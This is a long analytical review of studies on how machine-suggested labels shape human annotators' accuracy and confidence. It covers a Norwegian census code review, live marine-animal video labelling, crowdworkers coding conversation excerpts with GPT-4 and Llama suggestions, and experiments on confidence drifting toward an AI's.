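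It is hard to tell how much doubt the symbols reflect. Of the images that two people reviewed, 4.7% had an uncertain label. The reviewers agreed on nearly all of these (4.5% of all images reviewed twice) and disagreed on the rest (0.2%). They agreed more often on these than on images where both were certain, which is odd if the symbols mark difficult cases. Perhaps reviewers often used them for crossed-out codes that both could read easily. The published figures don't count each symbol separately, but the labels are public, so someone could do this.

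Pedersen and colleagues suggest a further review that would help test the explanation based on the model's accuracy. It would include a random 3% of the images on which the model was highly confident. Reviewers would then see mostly correct labels, while the handwriting and symbols stayed the same. If they became less sure of themselves when they disagreed with a label, the model's poor record would look like an important reason for their confidence in the original study. The researchers would have to ask reviewers how confident they were about each image, which they did not propose.

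### Whether one reviewer is enough

Pedersen and colleagues had a second reviewer check a random 10% of the images. They found 86.4% agreement and 8.9% disagreement, with the remaining 4.7% marked uncertain, and concluded that one reviewer per image is enough.

| Answers from the two reviewers | Share of doubly reviewed images |
|---|---|
| Both accepted the machine label | 29.2% |
| Both replaced it with the same code | 57.2% |
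| One accepted it, the other replaced it | 4.0% |
| Both replaced it, with different codes | 4.9% |
| Uncertain | 4.7% |

The preprint reports that both reviewers accepted the machine label on 33.83% of images, but does not make clear what this is a percentage of. The 2024 paper specifies that it is a percentage of the images on which the reviewers agreed. These made up 86.4% of the doubly reviewed images, so both reviewers accepted the machine label on 29.2% of all doubly reviewed images.

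The 8.9% is the rate at which two reviewers disagreed, though the researchers call it an error rate and consider it good enough for such difficult images. When two people give different codes, at least one is wrong, so these disagreements alone imply an average error rate of between about 4.5% and 8.9% per reviewer. Any mistakes that both reviewers made in the same way add to that. The centre's usual limit for human transcribers is 3%, so a single reviewer does not, on average, meet it on these images.

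One reviewer may still be enough for the census as a whole. The 90,000 images are less than 4% of the total, so even a 9% error rate among them would add only about 0.35 percentage points to the overall error rate. One reviewer is less likely to be enough for rare occupations. In the reviewed images, the model misread some of the rarest codes every time, so historians counting people in those occupations depend heavily on the reviewers' accuracy.

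Beck and colleagues' warning that agreement may overstate quality applies to the Norwegian study, because both reviewers saw the same machine label. Statisticians call this dependent verification, where the checker sees the first coder's answer, as opposed to independent verification, where the checker does not. Statistics Sweden (1986) covers the two in separate sections of a document on controlling the quality of coding.

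Comparing two reviewers' codes cannot reveal errors in the 29.2% of images on which both accepted the machine's label, because their codes always match. Reviewers who misread an image independently will often type different codes, which exposes the error. If a tenth of the labels that both accepted were wrong, 2.9% of the doubly reviewed images would contain an error that this comparison could not reveal.

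Two reviewers probably overlook the same errors more often than chance would predict, because a badly cropped digit that makes the machine label look plausible to one is likely to do the same to the other. If the reviewer who accepted a label had overlooked an error every time the other changed it, each would have missed about 3% of the wrong labels. By chance, both would then have missed the same error on about 6 images in 9,000, but the true number could be much higher.

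The 57.2% of images on which both reviewers typed the same replacement are better evidence, since neither could have copied that code from the screen. The reviewers may still have misread the handwriting in the same way. Pedersen and colleagues show a code that a human transcriber read as 533 and the model correctly read as 555. The top strokes of the fives had shifted, which is hard to notice without knowing these forms. Some answers could also match because colleagues discussed a hard image that they both had to label.

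Pedersen's own part in the review also complicates the findings. He had helped develop the model and had worked with the images for years, so his labels may have been better than an ordinary reviewer's. The study doesn't give agreement rates for individual reviewers, so it is impossible to tell whether he raised or lowered the average.

Pedersen and colleagues' figures for repeated images seem inconsistent. They say that reviewers saw about 14% of their own images a second time, but report an average of 179 repeats each, which is only 1.4% of a reviewer's 13,000 images. The data record, the Norwegian Historical Data Centre's *3-digit occupation code images from the Norwegian census of 1950* (2023), lists 90,000 originals and 9,000 copies. Split among seven reviewers, the copies come to about 1,286 each, and 14% of that is 180. The 14% therefore probably refers to the copies. If so, about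 1,250 copies went back to the person who had labelled the original, and only about 7,750 images had two different reviewers.

Three reviewers gave every repeated image the same label as before, and the other four changed two or three. Those changes affected less than 1% of the repeats, while different reviewers disagreed on 8.9% of images. Most disagreements therefore seem to come from lasting differences in how people read the digits or applied the rules, and fewer from careless slips. A reviewer who rechecked her own work would find almost nothing to make her doubt it, even on codes a colleague read differently. The comparison may overstate the difference, because the program grouped images by machine label and could have shown a copy close to its original.

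The centre already preferred a single check before this study. In *De fødte, de gifte og de døde*, a history of the university's work with population records, Thorvaldsen (2023) writes that proofreading a transcription proved better than transcribing everything twice, for ergonomic reasons. The centre also looks for errors without relying on a second reader, by searching for improbable combinations, such as teenage widows, and by comparing records of the same person in different sources. Pedersen and colleagues proposed comparing records to check the occupation codes, which could reveal a mistake that two reviewers had both made.

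A more direct test would have some people read a sample of the same images without the machine label. If they often gave a different code where both original reviewers had accepted the machine's, the researchers could check those images against the full census page. This would show how many errors had counted as agreement, and whether the reviewer who worried about being influenced had good reason to.

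## Labelling live video with and without machine suggestions

The Norwegian reviewers could look at a digit for as long as they liked, but someone counting dolphins from a boat may have only a few seconds before the animal dives. In *Man and the Machine* (2024), Radeta, Freitas and colleagues studied 34 people labelling sea animals in video under this kind of time pressure. They compared experts with non-experts, and labelling with and without a classifier's suggestions. The suggestions helped non-experts most.

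The accuracy and timing results show what people labelled and when, but not how sure they felt when they disagreed with the software, so any conclusion about their confidence is an inference.

### The task and the model

Observers on ships record the marine animals they see, and researchers use the counts as an indicator of biodiversity. To reproduce the observers' task, Radeta and colleagues collected 28 video clips. Sixteen, about 31 minutes in all, were filmed with a phone on the front deck during four dolphin-watching trips. The other twelve, about 27 minutes in all, came from YouTube and showed whales, seabirds, turtles and seals.

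Each of the five labels stood for one kind of animal. "Whales" meant baleen whales, such as the blue whale, and "dolphins" meant toothed cetaceans, such as the bottlenose dolphin. Read literally, these definitions class sperm whales as dolphins, so a non-expert who disagreed with the software about a sperm whale might have seen the animal clearly but not known the definitions.

Most labelling programs let people pause the video, slow it down or zoom in, but a live feed does not. Radeta and colleagues point out that annotators then have to divide their attention between the video and the machine's suggestions. They built a simple interface for the study and kept the number of labels small, because people have to choose quickly. In any live task, another animal may also appear while the annotator is dealing with a wrong suggestion.

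The suggestions came from an image-recognition model that Radeta and colleagues trained on 10,010 pictures and altered copies of them. Two team members with long experience of marine species had marked the animals by hand. The researchers then tested the model on 15 clips, three for each kind of animal.

| Animal | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seabirds | 88.54% |
| Sea turtles | 87.87% |
| Seals | 68.04% |
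| Whales | 59.69% |
| Dolphins | 48.75% |
| Average | 70.58% |

The model was worst at recognising dolphins, even though the tool was meant for dolphin-watching trips. An annotator could not use these percentages directly to decide when to overrule the model, because they seem to measure how well it recognised dolphins in clips that showed them. The annotator needs to know how often a "dolphin" suggestion is right. A model could miss half the dolphins and still be right almost every time it suggested one.

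With a model like that, the annotator's usual problem would be a dolphin the model failed to mark. This resembles Skitka's flight simulator study, where people with a monitoring aid missed more of the events it failed to announce than people without one did. It differs from the cases in earlier sections, because a person who labels an animal the software missed is adding a label rather than overruling one.

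Radeta and colleagues measured the model's accuracy by adding up how long it spotted the animals in each clip. They chose this because the usual measures, which compare the boxes drawn around objects, would have required much more labelling. But a total can hide timing errors. If a dolphin is visible from second 10 to second 20 and the label runs from second 12 to second 22, the total is the correct ten seconds, even though the label starts and ends two seconds late.

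### Who benefited from the suggestions

With suggestions, non-experts came close to the experts' level. The benefit was greatest when an animal was only partly or briefly visible. Experts did about as well as the model or better. Petteri Nurmi, one of Radeta's co-authors, says that AI made amateurs' observations more accurate and had no effect on those of experts (*AI making waves in marine data collection*, a news article from HIIT, a computing institute in Helsinki). With 34 annotators, at least one of the two groups had no more than 17 members, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

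The model helped even though Radeta and colleagues also report that the human annotators were better overall at recognising the animals. A less accurate model can still help if it detects animals that the person misses. If a person and a model each detect 70% of the animals and their misses are independent, together they detect 91%. The real gain would be smaller, because a half-submerged seal is hard for both to detect, and the person also has to reject the model's false alarms.

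Accepting a suggestion can mean something different when labelling live video. A TACA user had already coded a sentence when the classifier disagreed with her, but an annotator watching a live feed may not have noticed a seal until the software flagged it. She can then look, see the seal and label it without giving up any judgement of her own. The same large gain in non-experts' overall accuracy could have come from labelling things they had missed, while feeling no less sure of themselves, or from abandoning their own wrong answers for the machine's right ones, which is more likely to involve self-doubt.

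The lack of an effect on experts is just as hard to interpret, because an expert who ignores the suggestions will end up with the same labels as one who wavers over each suggestion before keeping her own answer.

### How the labels worked as training data

In a follow-up study with 51,963 images, Radeta and colleagues used the annotators' labels to train new models. Labels that combined AI suggestions with expert judgement gave the best results. The researchers think the AI made the experts' labels more consistent, and so easier to learn from, by reducing latency and overflow. Latency is the delay between an animal's appearance and the start of its label, and overflow is the time a label continues after the animal has gone. At 30 frames a second, a label that starts one second late misses 30 frames in which the animal is visible.

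This seems to conflict with Nurmi's statement that AI had no effect on expert observations. The most likely explanation is that experts already knew which animal they were looking at, and the suggestions helped them mark when it appeared and disappeared. But Radeta and colleagues also warn that AI assistance can make labels overflow, so it does not improve everyone's timing.

The follow-up study shows that working with suggestions can make an expert's labels more useful to a project, but it does not show that she trusts those labels more. She might even trust them less if she knows that the software influenced when she started and stopped.

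### When a late label is a sign of doubt

An annotator who labels a dolphin two seconds late may have doubted what she saw, or she may have been looking at another part of the screen, reading the suggestion or waiting for a clearer view. Response times include all of these delays, but only those caused by doubt are relevant to self-confidence.

People disagree about when an event starts, so it is hard to say what counts as late. For *Uncovering Anomalous Events for Marine Environmental Monitoring via Visual Anomaly Detection* (2025), 16 people marked the start and end of events in 25 marine videos. Their highest agreement scores were about 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two people agree completely.

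The researchers used the average of the 16 answers as the best available estimate of the truth. If 12 people think a frame belongs to an event, the frame scores 0.75. In some videos the scores change abruptly because nearly everyone agrees on when the event begins. In others the scores rise and fall gradually, and an annotator who starts later than the rest may have a stricter idea of what counts as the event. A study of hesitation should use videos where the scores change abruptly.

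An extra label also takes time to read and consider, but suggestions can still speed up video work when people don't have to keep pace with a live feed. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, asked 18 annotators to mark where events began and ended and to label them with terms such as "normal" or "abnormal". Over 180 sessions, mean annotation time was 23.11% lower with machine suggestions, and 13 of the 18 annotators (about 72%) were faster. The suggestions made annotators more consistent with one another but brought them no closer to a human consensus.

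Annotators can hesitate over a machine's suggestion and still finish sooner. If the software has already drawn a boundary, an annotator might save ten seconds of drawing and spend three wondering whether to move it, for a net saving of seven seconds. The five people who were no faster may have hesitated more, or they may already have been quick at the task.

Researchers could separate these causes better by comparing response times in three situations. Suppose people take 1.5 seconds to label an animal with no suggestion, 1.8 seconds when the suggestion matches the label they would have chosen anyway, and 2.6 seconds when it conflicts. As a first estimate, reading the suggestion takes 0.3 seconds and dealing with the conflict takes another 0.8. But a matching suggestion may also help people recognise the animal. If it saves them 0.2 seconds, reading takes 0.5 seconds and dealing with the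 conflict takes 0.6.

People might spend even those 0.6 seconds doubting the software. To find out whether they doubted themselves, the researchers would have to ask how confident they were. A live feed leaves no time for that question, so they could perhaps replay the moment soon afterwards and ask then.

In live video, the longest hesitations can also disappear from the data. An annotator who is still undecided when a dolphin dives may never label it, so the researchers record a miss with no response time. If doubt grew, the average response time could stay the same or even fall while misses rose. Average response times are therefore a poor measure of hesitation in live work unless researchers also report misses. Even then, a miss can mean that the annotator never saw the animal.

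### Choosing which software to listen to

Annotators normally have to work with whatever model a project gives them. In *An Investigation of Human Annotators' AI Teammate Selection and Compliance Behaviours*, an exploratory master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Tse (2024) let participants choose which of several AI agents to receive label suggestions from. Participants then decided whether to follow the suggestions.

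Several things influenced which agent participants chose, including its overall accuracy, its recent accuracy and their own record of following suggestions. Accuracy is a sensible basis for the choice, though a reviewer without an answer key would not know it. Relying on one's own record could be self-reinforcing, because a person who drops an agent she seldom follows loses the chance to discover that it was right when she overruled it.

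Once participants had a suggestion, they considered whether it matched their own top choice and whether it offered a new perspective. These two reasons for accepting a label have different implications for confidence. A person who accepts a label because it matches her first choice has not deferred to anyone, and may become surer of herself. If she accepts it because it draws her attention to something new, she has changed her mind, or at least added to what she had considered.

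Tse also found that most participants used limited evidence to make up narratives about why the agents behaved differently. These narratives could affect how they interpret a disagreement. A participant who has decided that an agent is careless can dismiss its label without rechecking her own, but she may start to doubt herself if she thinks it notices subtle cases. TACA's users gave the model this kind of credit when they assumed that it must have some reason for its labels.

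These findings are about participants' choices and explanations, and do not show how confident participants were when they overruled an agent. Because the study was exploratory, its results are better treated as ideas to test than as estimates of how annotators generally behave.

### Whether annotators compete with the software

In *Man and the Machine*, Radeta and colleagues compared people's performance with the model's, but neither the title nor the comparison shows that the annotators felt they were competing. Competition in the psychological sense would mean that they tried to answer before the software did, or resisted its suggestions to prove themselves better.

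The evidence that people see labelling software as a rival is weak and mostly indirect. People do compare themselves with it. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), a study of citizen science, participants completed 150 trials, first by themselves and then with recommendations from an AI. How they rated the AI's performance relative to their own affected whether its recommendations made them more accurate. But this need not involve rivalry, because someone who believes she is better than the software has a reason to ignore it even if she has no wish to beat it.

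Novices in that study improved with recommendations but did not reach the AI's accuracy. They could have matched it by accepting every recommendation, so they must have rejected more right ones than wrong ones. Competitive annotators would make this mistake, but so would overconfident ones. Highly proficient users generally recognised when to follow the AI, which suggests that skill explains at least part of the difference.

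The stories that Tse's participants told about their AI teammates are weak evidence of rivalry. It is easier to compete with something that appears to have a character, but people can attribute a character to software without wanting to defeat it. The participants were also choosing whose help to accept, which people don't usually do with opponents.

Competition between annotators and the software is particularly hard to detect in live video because everyone has to hurry. An annotator who answers before the suggestion appears may be trying to beat the software or to label a dolphin before it dives. She may also want to form her own judgement first, like the researcher in Jiang's interviews who objected that she could not "unsee" a suggestion.

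## Crowdworkers who felt surer when shown suggested labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers, people paid to do short online tasks, apply a codebook to excerpts from recorded conversations. Those who saw a language model's suggestions reported more confidence in their answers than those who saw none, and chose labels much closer to the model's. The studies of restaurant reviews, census forms and sea animals can't show whether machine labels raise or lower confidence, because none of them collected confidence ratings from people both with and without suggestions.

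The researchers asked about confidence once, after the whole task, so their result does not show how sure anyone felt when overruling a suggestion.

### The excerpts and the groups

The main experiment used 200 excerpts from small-group conversations held in New York in 2022 about vaccine decisions and the help people had found during the Covid-19 pandemic. Community workers had written a codebook of 20 labels under seven themes. The theme "External motivations", for instance, includes the labels "Employers" and "Family & Friends". A partial replication used 200 excerpts from conversations held in Boston before its 2021 mayoral election, with a codebook of 41 labels under nine themes. The excerpts averaged 592 characters, or roughly 100 words.

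Annotators ticked every label that applied to an excerpt, or none. They could therefore overrule the machine by leaving a suggested label unticked or by ticking one it had not suggested.

The task left plenty of room for doubt. When 15 people labelled the same 19 New York excerpts in a preliminary exercise, their agreement was low to medium, depending on the label. The codebook may not always have helped, since the version in the preprint uses the same example, a sentence about a church helping someone to find childcare, for both fear of the virus and civic organisations.

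Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted as the crowd's choice if at least three of them ticked it. The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw the model's labels listed below the excerpt after the words "Suggested tags:". A third saw the same list introduced as "Suggested tags from AI:", and a fourth saw the suggested labels highlighted in colour among the answer options. The preprint also calls the highlighted labels "pre-filled", but it is unclear whether the boxes were already ticked. If they were, accepting a label took no action, as in the Norwegian census review.

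These four groups worked on the New York excerpts, and the suggestions came from OpenAI's GPT-4. A fifth New York group saw text suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1. Boston had a control group and a group that saw text suggestions from GPT-4.

The preprint reports 410 annotators, while the abstract of the published version gives 350. The design required 350 people, because seven groups each needed five labels for each of 200 excerpts, or 7,000 annotations in total, and each person was to label 20 excerpts. The preprint mentions that the researchers reassigned some tasks, some annotators completed fewer than 20 excerpts, and some excerpts had more than five annotators. The larger number probably includes the extra annotators. Either way, each group had between 50 and 60 members.

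The crowdworkers were in the United States or Britain, spoke English as a first language and had at least some college education. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them about $12 an hour.

### The confidence ratings

After the last excerpt, annotators answered the question "Overall, how confident do you feel in your answers on this task?" on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated how well they understood the labelling task, how well they understood the community's concerns, and how well they could explain those concerns to someone. The instructions told them their answers would not reflect on their performance.

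In New York, the groups that saw suggestions gave higher ratings than the control group on all four questions, and the differences were statistically significant. Schroeder and colleagues plot the average ratings but do not tabulate them, and they describe the effects only as small to medium. They measured the effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

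With 50 people in each of two groups and one answer per person, the effect size d must reach about 0.5 to pass the preprint's significance threshold. The effects were therefore probably closer to medium than to small, unless the researchers pooled several groups for the test. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8, a d of 0.5 would be a rise of 0.4 points, for example from 3.6 to 4.0, which is noticeable but would not make doubtful annotators certain.

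The Boston result is unclear because the preprint contradicts itself. One sentence lists task confidence both as a rating that rose significantly and as one that did not. One of these mentions was probably meant to be understanding of the task, which was among the four survey questions but is missing from the sentence. The preprint's tables don't include the survey answers, so they don't show which mention is wrong. Ratings of how well people understood the community did rise, but the Boston replication should not count as evidence for or against a rise in confidence.

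### How far the labels moved

The researchers measured the model's influence as the share of its labels that the crowd also chose. If GPT-4 gave an excerpt three labels and the crowd chose two of them, the overlap was two thirds. Labels the crowd added did not affect this figure. The first column below shows how often annotators in the New York control group, who never saw GPT-4's labels, happened to choose them.

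| Annotators who chose the label | No suggestions (compared with GPT-4) | GPT-4's suggestions | Llama's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

Agreement with GPT-4 more than doubled at the usual threshold of three of the five annotators. Highlighting the labels had the strongest effect on unanimity, which rose from 8% to 38%, but all five annotators had read the same suggestion.

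These percentages describe group decisions, but they also put bounds on how often individuals chose the model's labels. The average number of people who chose a suggested label equals the sum of the shares of those labels chosen by at least one, two, three, four and five people. Only the last three shares are known, but the first two must lie between the share for three people and 100%. An average annotator who saw GPT-4's suggestions therefore ticked between 65% and 78% of the suggested labels, compared with between 30% and 54% in the control group. The suggestions had a large influence, but annotators still left between 22% and 35% of them unticked.

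Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI seems to have changed little. They rated the suggestions about as helpful and accurate as the other groups did, and spent almost the same time on each excerpt as people who saw the same list without the disclosure (78.8 seconds versus 78.0). The preprint does not report a direct comparison of these two groups' confidence. People who saw only "Suggested tags:" may also have guessed that software produced them, in which case both groups believed much the same thing about where the tags came from.

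The lack of an effect doesn't conflict with the experiments on algorithm aversion, where people had seen the model make mistakes. The crowdworkers never received the correct answers, so even those inclined to distrust AI had no confirmed mistake to base that distrust on.

People can shift towards a machine's labels without the labels as a whole becoming less varied. Belcavello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, studied annotation for FrameNet, a resource that groups words by the type of situation, or frame, they evoke. Annotators who worked with a language model used a more diverse set of frames than those who worked without one. This is compatible with the New York result, because a model can introduce each annotator to categories they would not have thought of and still lead them all to the same ones.

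### Scoring a model against labels it helped to produce

Researchers often test a model by comparing its labels with labels from people. Pangakis and Wolken (2025), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, consider this essential because they found GPT-4's performance varied considerably between tasks, even within the same dataset. The test becomes circular if people saw the model's labels first, since the model then gets credit for answers it suggested.

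Schroeder and colleagues found that the same model labels scored higher when judged against people who had seen the model's suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided New York crowd and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

One example is the label "Basing decisions on data", which was for speakers who mentioned evidence when explaining a vaccine decision. The unaided crowd gave it to 4 excerpts, and the crowd with suggestions gave it to 19. GPT-4's F1 score for the label was 0.36 when measured against the unaided crowd and 0.81 against the crowd with suggestions. The preprint does not say how many of these excerpts GPT-4 had given the label to, but only 18 fits both scores. GPT-4 would then have matched all 4 of the unaided crowd's choices and 15 of the other crowd's 19.

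| | Judged against the unaided crowd | Judged against the crowd with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts the crowd gave the label | 4 | 19 |
| Excerpts GPT-4 gave the label | 18 | 18 |
| Excerpts where both gave it | 4 | 15 |
| F1 score | 0.36 | 0.81 |

The F1 score is twice the number of matches divided by the sum of the two counts, so it is 8/22 in the first case and 30/37 in the second. GPT-4 appears to have wrongly applied the label to 14 excerpts when judged against the unaided crowd, but only 3 of its 18 labels look wrong when judged against the crowd with suggestions.

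Another table in the preprint compares the two models with each other and lists GPT-4's count for this label as 12. That can't be right if the score was 0.81, because 12 labels could score at most 0.77 against 19.

This also affects what researchers would conclude about the conversations. Schroeder and colleagues point out that basing decisions on data went from the rarest personal motivation to joint second. That theme had only three labels, so this label was still tied for last, and the change in rank was smaller than it sounds. The change in the count is a bigger problem, because a health department that wanted to know how often residents mentioned evidence would get an answer nearly five times as high if its annotators had used suggestions.

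The unaided crowd was not necessarily right. With 20 labels to consider, people may overlook a passing mention of research, and at least three of the five have to notice it before it counts. The suggestions may have corrected some of these omissions. But the prompt had asked the models for a "comprehensive" set of labels, so they may have applied the codebook more generously than its writers intended. The community workers who wrote the New York codebook had also labelled excerpts from the conversations. Comparing both crowds' labels with theirs might have shown which crowd was closer to the intended meaning, but the preprint does not report such a comparison.

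Asking another model would not have been a good substitute. Llama scored 0.62 when the researchers used GPT-4's labels as the answer key, well above either model's score against the unaided crowd's labels. (The individual scores in the table for this comparison average only 0.44, but the other columns imply the 0.62 reported in the text.) The two models may share a reading of the codebook that people don't, so an annotator who is unsure about one model's suggestion should not be much reassured if the other agrees.

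### What one rating at the end can hide

People can finish a task more confident overall even if they doubted themselves each time they disagreed with the machine. Suppose an annotator accepts the suggested labels for 14 excerpts and would rate her confidence in those answers at 4.5 out of 5, but overrules the suggestions for 6 others and would rate those answers at 2.5. Her average is 3.9. Someone who worked alone and would rate every answer at 3.6 would look less confident, even though he was much surer than she was about the 6 excerpts on which she overruled the model.

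Annotators probably don't calculate an average like this. In Rouault and colleagues' dot task, feedback raised people's overall self-ratings. A suggestion that matches an annotator's own answer might feel like feedback, even though it does not show that the answer is right. If so, annotators who saw suggestions might rate themselves higher at the end without having felt surer of each label as they chose it.

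The ratings also can't show whether the extra confidence was justified. Testing this calibration requires an answer key for at least some of the excerpts. The study's closest substitute was a set of test questions based on excerpts that nearly everyone had labelled the same way in the preliminary exercise. Each annotator answered two. The overall failure rate was 11.6%, and it did not differ significantly between people with and without suggestions.

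This suggests, as Schroeder and colleagues say, that the suggested labels did not stop people from doing the basic task, but it is a weak test of anything more. The New York questions were easy by design, since 13 or 14 out of 15 people had agreed on the label for each. A group of 50 people gave only about 100 answers, so two groups of that size would have to differ by about nine percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The annotators could have become somewhat better or worse at the task without the test detecting it.

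Asking about confidence for each excerpt would have helped. The researchers did ask annotators who saw suggestions to rate them after every excerpt as helpful and accurate overall, somewhat, or not at all, and the average rating was 1.24 on a scale from 0 to 2. But a low rating shows that the annotator doubted the suggestion, not whether she also doubted herself.

### Why they may have felt surer

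The simplest explanation is that the suggested labels reassured annotators. An annotator reads an excerpt, thinks of "Employers", and then sees it in the list. This must have happened often, because people in the control group chose between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's labels without seeing them. But those figures also mean that annotators saw many labels they would not have thought of. TACA's users responded to such mismatches by wondering what they had missed.

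The order of events may explain why TACA's users talked about their own errors while the crowdworkers felt confident. TACA's users had already finished coding, so a mismatch implied that somebody had made a mistake. The crowdworkers saw the suggestions before committing to anything, so someone who had not thought of a label could add it, perhaps without feeling that she had been wrong. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in so many other ways.

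If reassurance were the cause, annotators who ticked more of the suggested labels should have ended the task more confident. Schroeder and colleagues do not report whether this happened. Even if they had reported it, the result could be hard to interpret, because people who are unsure of themselves may also accept more suggestions, which would hide the effect of reassurance.

The suggestions may instead have taught people how to use the codebook, a possibility Schroeder and colleagues raise. A definition such as "mentions considering data, research, or evidence" doesn't settle whether a speaker who followed her doctor's advice qualifies, and a few labelled excerpts can make that clearer. The annotators' higher ratings of their own understanding fit this explanation. The test questions don't support it, but they were probably too easy to reveal an improvement. A better test would remove the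 suggestions halfway through. Annotators should stay confident if they had learned the codebook and become less sure if they had relied on reassurance.

A problem with this kind of learning is that people learn the model's version of the codebook. GPT-4 scored only 0.20 against the unaided crowd on "Health Education & Support", and Schroeder and colleagues suspect that it understood the label differently from people. When the crowd saw suggestions, the score was 0.76. An annotator could come away with a clear and consistent idea of the label, and justifiably feel she had understood something, even if it wasn't what the community workers meant.

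Confidence can also rise when a model gives people more to think about but no answer to copy. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025), researchers built a dialogue system that discussed labels with annotators in a Socratic style and encouraged them to consider other readings. Annotators updated their labels where they thought it necessary, with higher confidence, and became more accurate on the only one of the two tasks with an answer key. Mere agreement with the machine is a less likely explanation for their confidence here. The result suggests that understanding the material better can make annotators surer, though it doesn't show that a plain list of suggested labels improves their understanding.

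The remaining explanation is that suggestions made the work easier, and people took the ease as a sign that they were doing well. The suggestions did not save time, though Schroeder and colleagues had predicted before the study that they would.

| Conversations | Suggestions | Average seconds per excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| New York | None | 54.3 |
| New York | GPT-4, highlighted | 66.2 |
| New York | GPT-4, text | 78.0 |
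| New York | GPT-4, text marked as from AI | 78.8 |
| New York | Llama, text | 91.1 |
| Boston | None | 72.2 |
| Boston | GPT-4, text | 84.4 |

Crowdworkers probably spent some of the extra time answering the question about the quality of the suggestions, which the control groups did not have to answer. That can't account for all of it, because the Llama group had the same question and layout as the group with GPT-4's text suggestions but took 13 seconds longer. Perhaps Llama's suggestions needed more thought, or the group happened to include slower readers.

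So the people who felt surer had not hurried, at least on average. But time is a poor measure of effort, since choosing among 20 labels from scratch may feel harder than checking a list of three even if it takes less time. The survey had no question about how difficult or tiring the task was, so ease may still have made people more confident. Schroeder and colleagues also note that annotators with different financial incentives might approve suggestions more quickly than these did.

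The question about the suggestions could have affected confidence directly. Annotators who saw suggestions had to judge the quality of the labels on every excerpt, while the control group only supplied labels. Judging someone else's work may make people feel more competent. It may also make them reread the excerpt and choose more carefully, in which case some of their confidence was justified. The comparison of both confidence and time would have been fairer if the control group had rated its own labels after each excerpt.

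## Confidence measured before and after a classifier disagrees

A researcher has to ask about the same item twice to find out what overruling a classifier does to someone's confidence. The person first labels the item alone and rates their confidence. They then see the machine label, give a final label and rate their confidence again. The crowdworkers rated their confidence only once, at the end of the task, so their ratings could not show whether it had changed.

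Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether a customer's message is a complaint or a question, and is 70% sure it is a complaint. These invented figures show four things that might happen next.

| Outcome | First answer | Machine label | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassured | Complaint, 70% sure | Complaint | Complaint, 85% sure |
| Shaken but unmoved | Complaint, 70% sure | Question | Complaint, 55% sure |
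| Persuaded | Complaint, 70% sure | Question | Question, 65% sure |
| More certain after overruling | Complaint, 70% sure | Question | Complaint, 80% sure |

The reviewer who was shaken and the one who became more certain look the same in a log of final labels, because both overruled the machine and kept "complaint". The persuaded reviewer's rating seems to have dropped by only five points, but it now refers to a different label. With two labels, being 65% sure of "question" means giving "complaint" a 35% chance, half the 70% she gave it before.

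The design also needs a comparison group that answers twice without seeing a machine label, since a second look at a difficult item can change someone's confidence by itself. Most of the experiments below measured confidence for each item, but some measured it only before the machine's answer, and one measured it only after people had learned whether they were right.

### Drifting towards the machine's confidence

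Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, occupation and marital status. Participants gave each guess on a slider that also recorded their confidence, from 51% to 100%. They judged 40 profiles alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right on 32 of its 40 profiles, and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%. Without its help, people were right about 64% of the time.

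In the middle stage, all participants gave an answer and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer. A third of them, the advisor group, completed the full two-step design by then giving a final answer and rating their confidence again. For another third, the computer adopted whichever answer had the higher confidence, and for the remaining third, it always adopted the AI's answer. Half of the participants learned after every profile whether they had been right.

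People's confidence in their own first answers moved towards the AI's average confidence. The gap between the two shrank while they worked with the AI (Cohen's d = 0.42) and was still smaller than at the start when they later worked without it (d = 0.30). Without feedback, these effects were 0.53 and 0.41. With feedback, the gap shrank by 0.32 while people worked with the AI, but in the last stage it was no longer significantly different from where it began. There was no detectable difference between making the final decision and only watching the AI make it.

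People gave these ratings before they saw the AI's answer to the profile in front of them. The ratings therefore reflect something carried over from earlier profiles, such as a sense of how sure one ought to sound, rather than a reaction to a particular disagreement. The advisor group's second ratings are closer to such a reaction. On average, their confidence in final answers was 3.0 percentage points away from the AI's, compared with 7.9 for their first answers. The gap was 3.3 points when they ended up agreeing with the AI and 6.8 when they overruled it.

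Li and colleagues had not controlled how difficult the profiles were, so they could not examine how confidence changed when, for instance, the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. But their figures allow a rough check on the overrules. The advisor group switched to the AI's answer on 19.1% of profiles and rejected it on 11.9%. Assuming that hardly anyone abandoned an answer the AI shared, they must have disagreed with it at first on about 31%. There were only two possible answers, so the AI's whole lead in accuracy of 16 percentage points must come from those profiles. If the advisor group was as accurate as everyone else, the AI was right and the person wrong on about 23.5% of profiles, and the reverse was true on about 7.4%.

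People were therefore right in only about 24% of disagreements, but they kept their own answer in 38%. Even if they had kept every right answer, at most 62% of their overrules could have been correct. Their average confidence after overruling was at least 74%, taking the AI's overall average as the reference point. So people who overruled this AI seem to have been too sure of themselves, although the calculation can't show whether overruling raised their confidence or it was already that high.

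The drift also made most people's calibration worse. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but had lower confidence than the AI, so moving towards its confidence level widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and had higher confidence than the AI, so the same shift improved their calibration. Before the AI appeared, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but afterwards there was no significant relationship.

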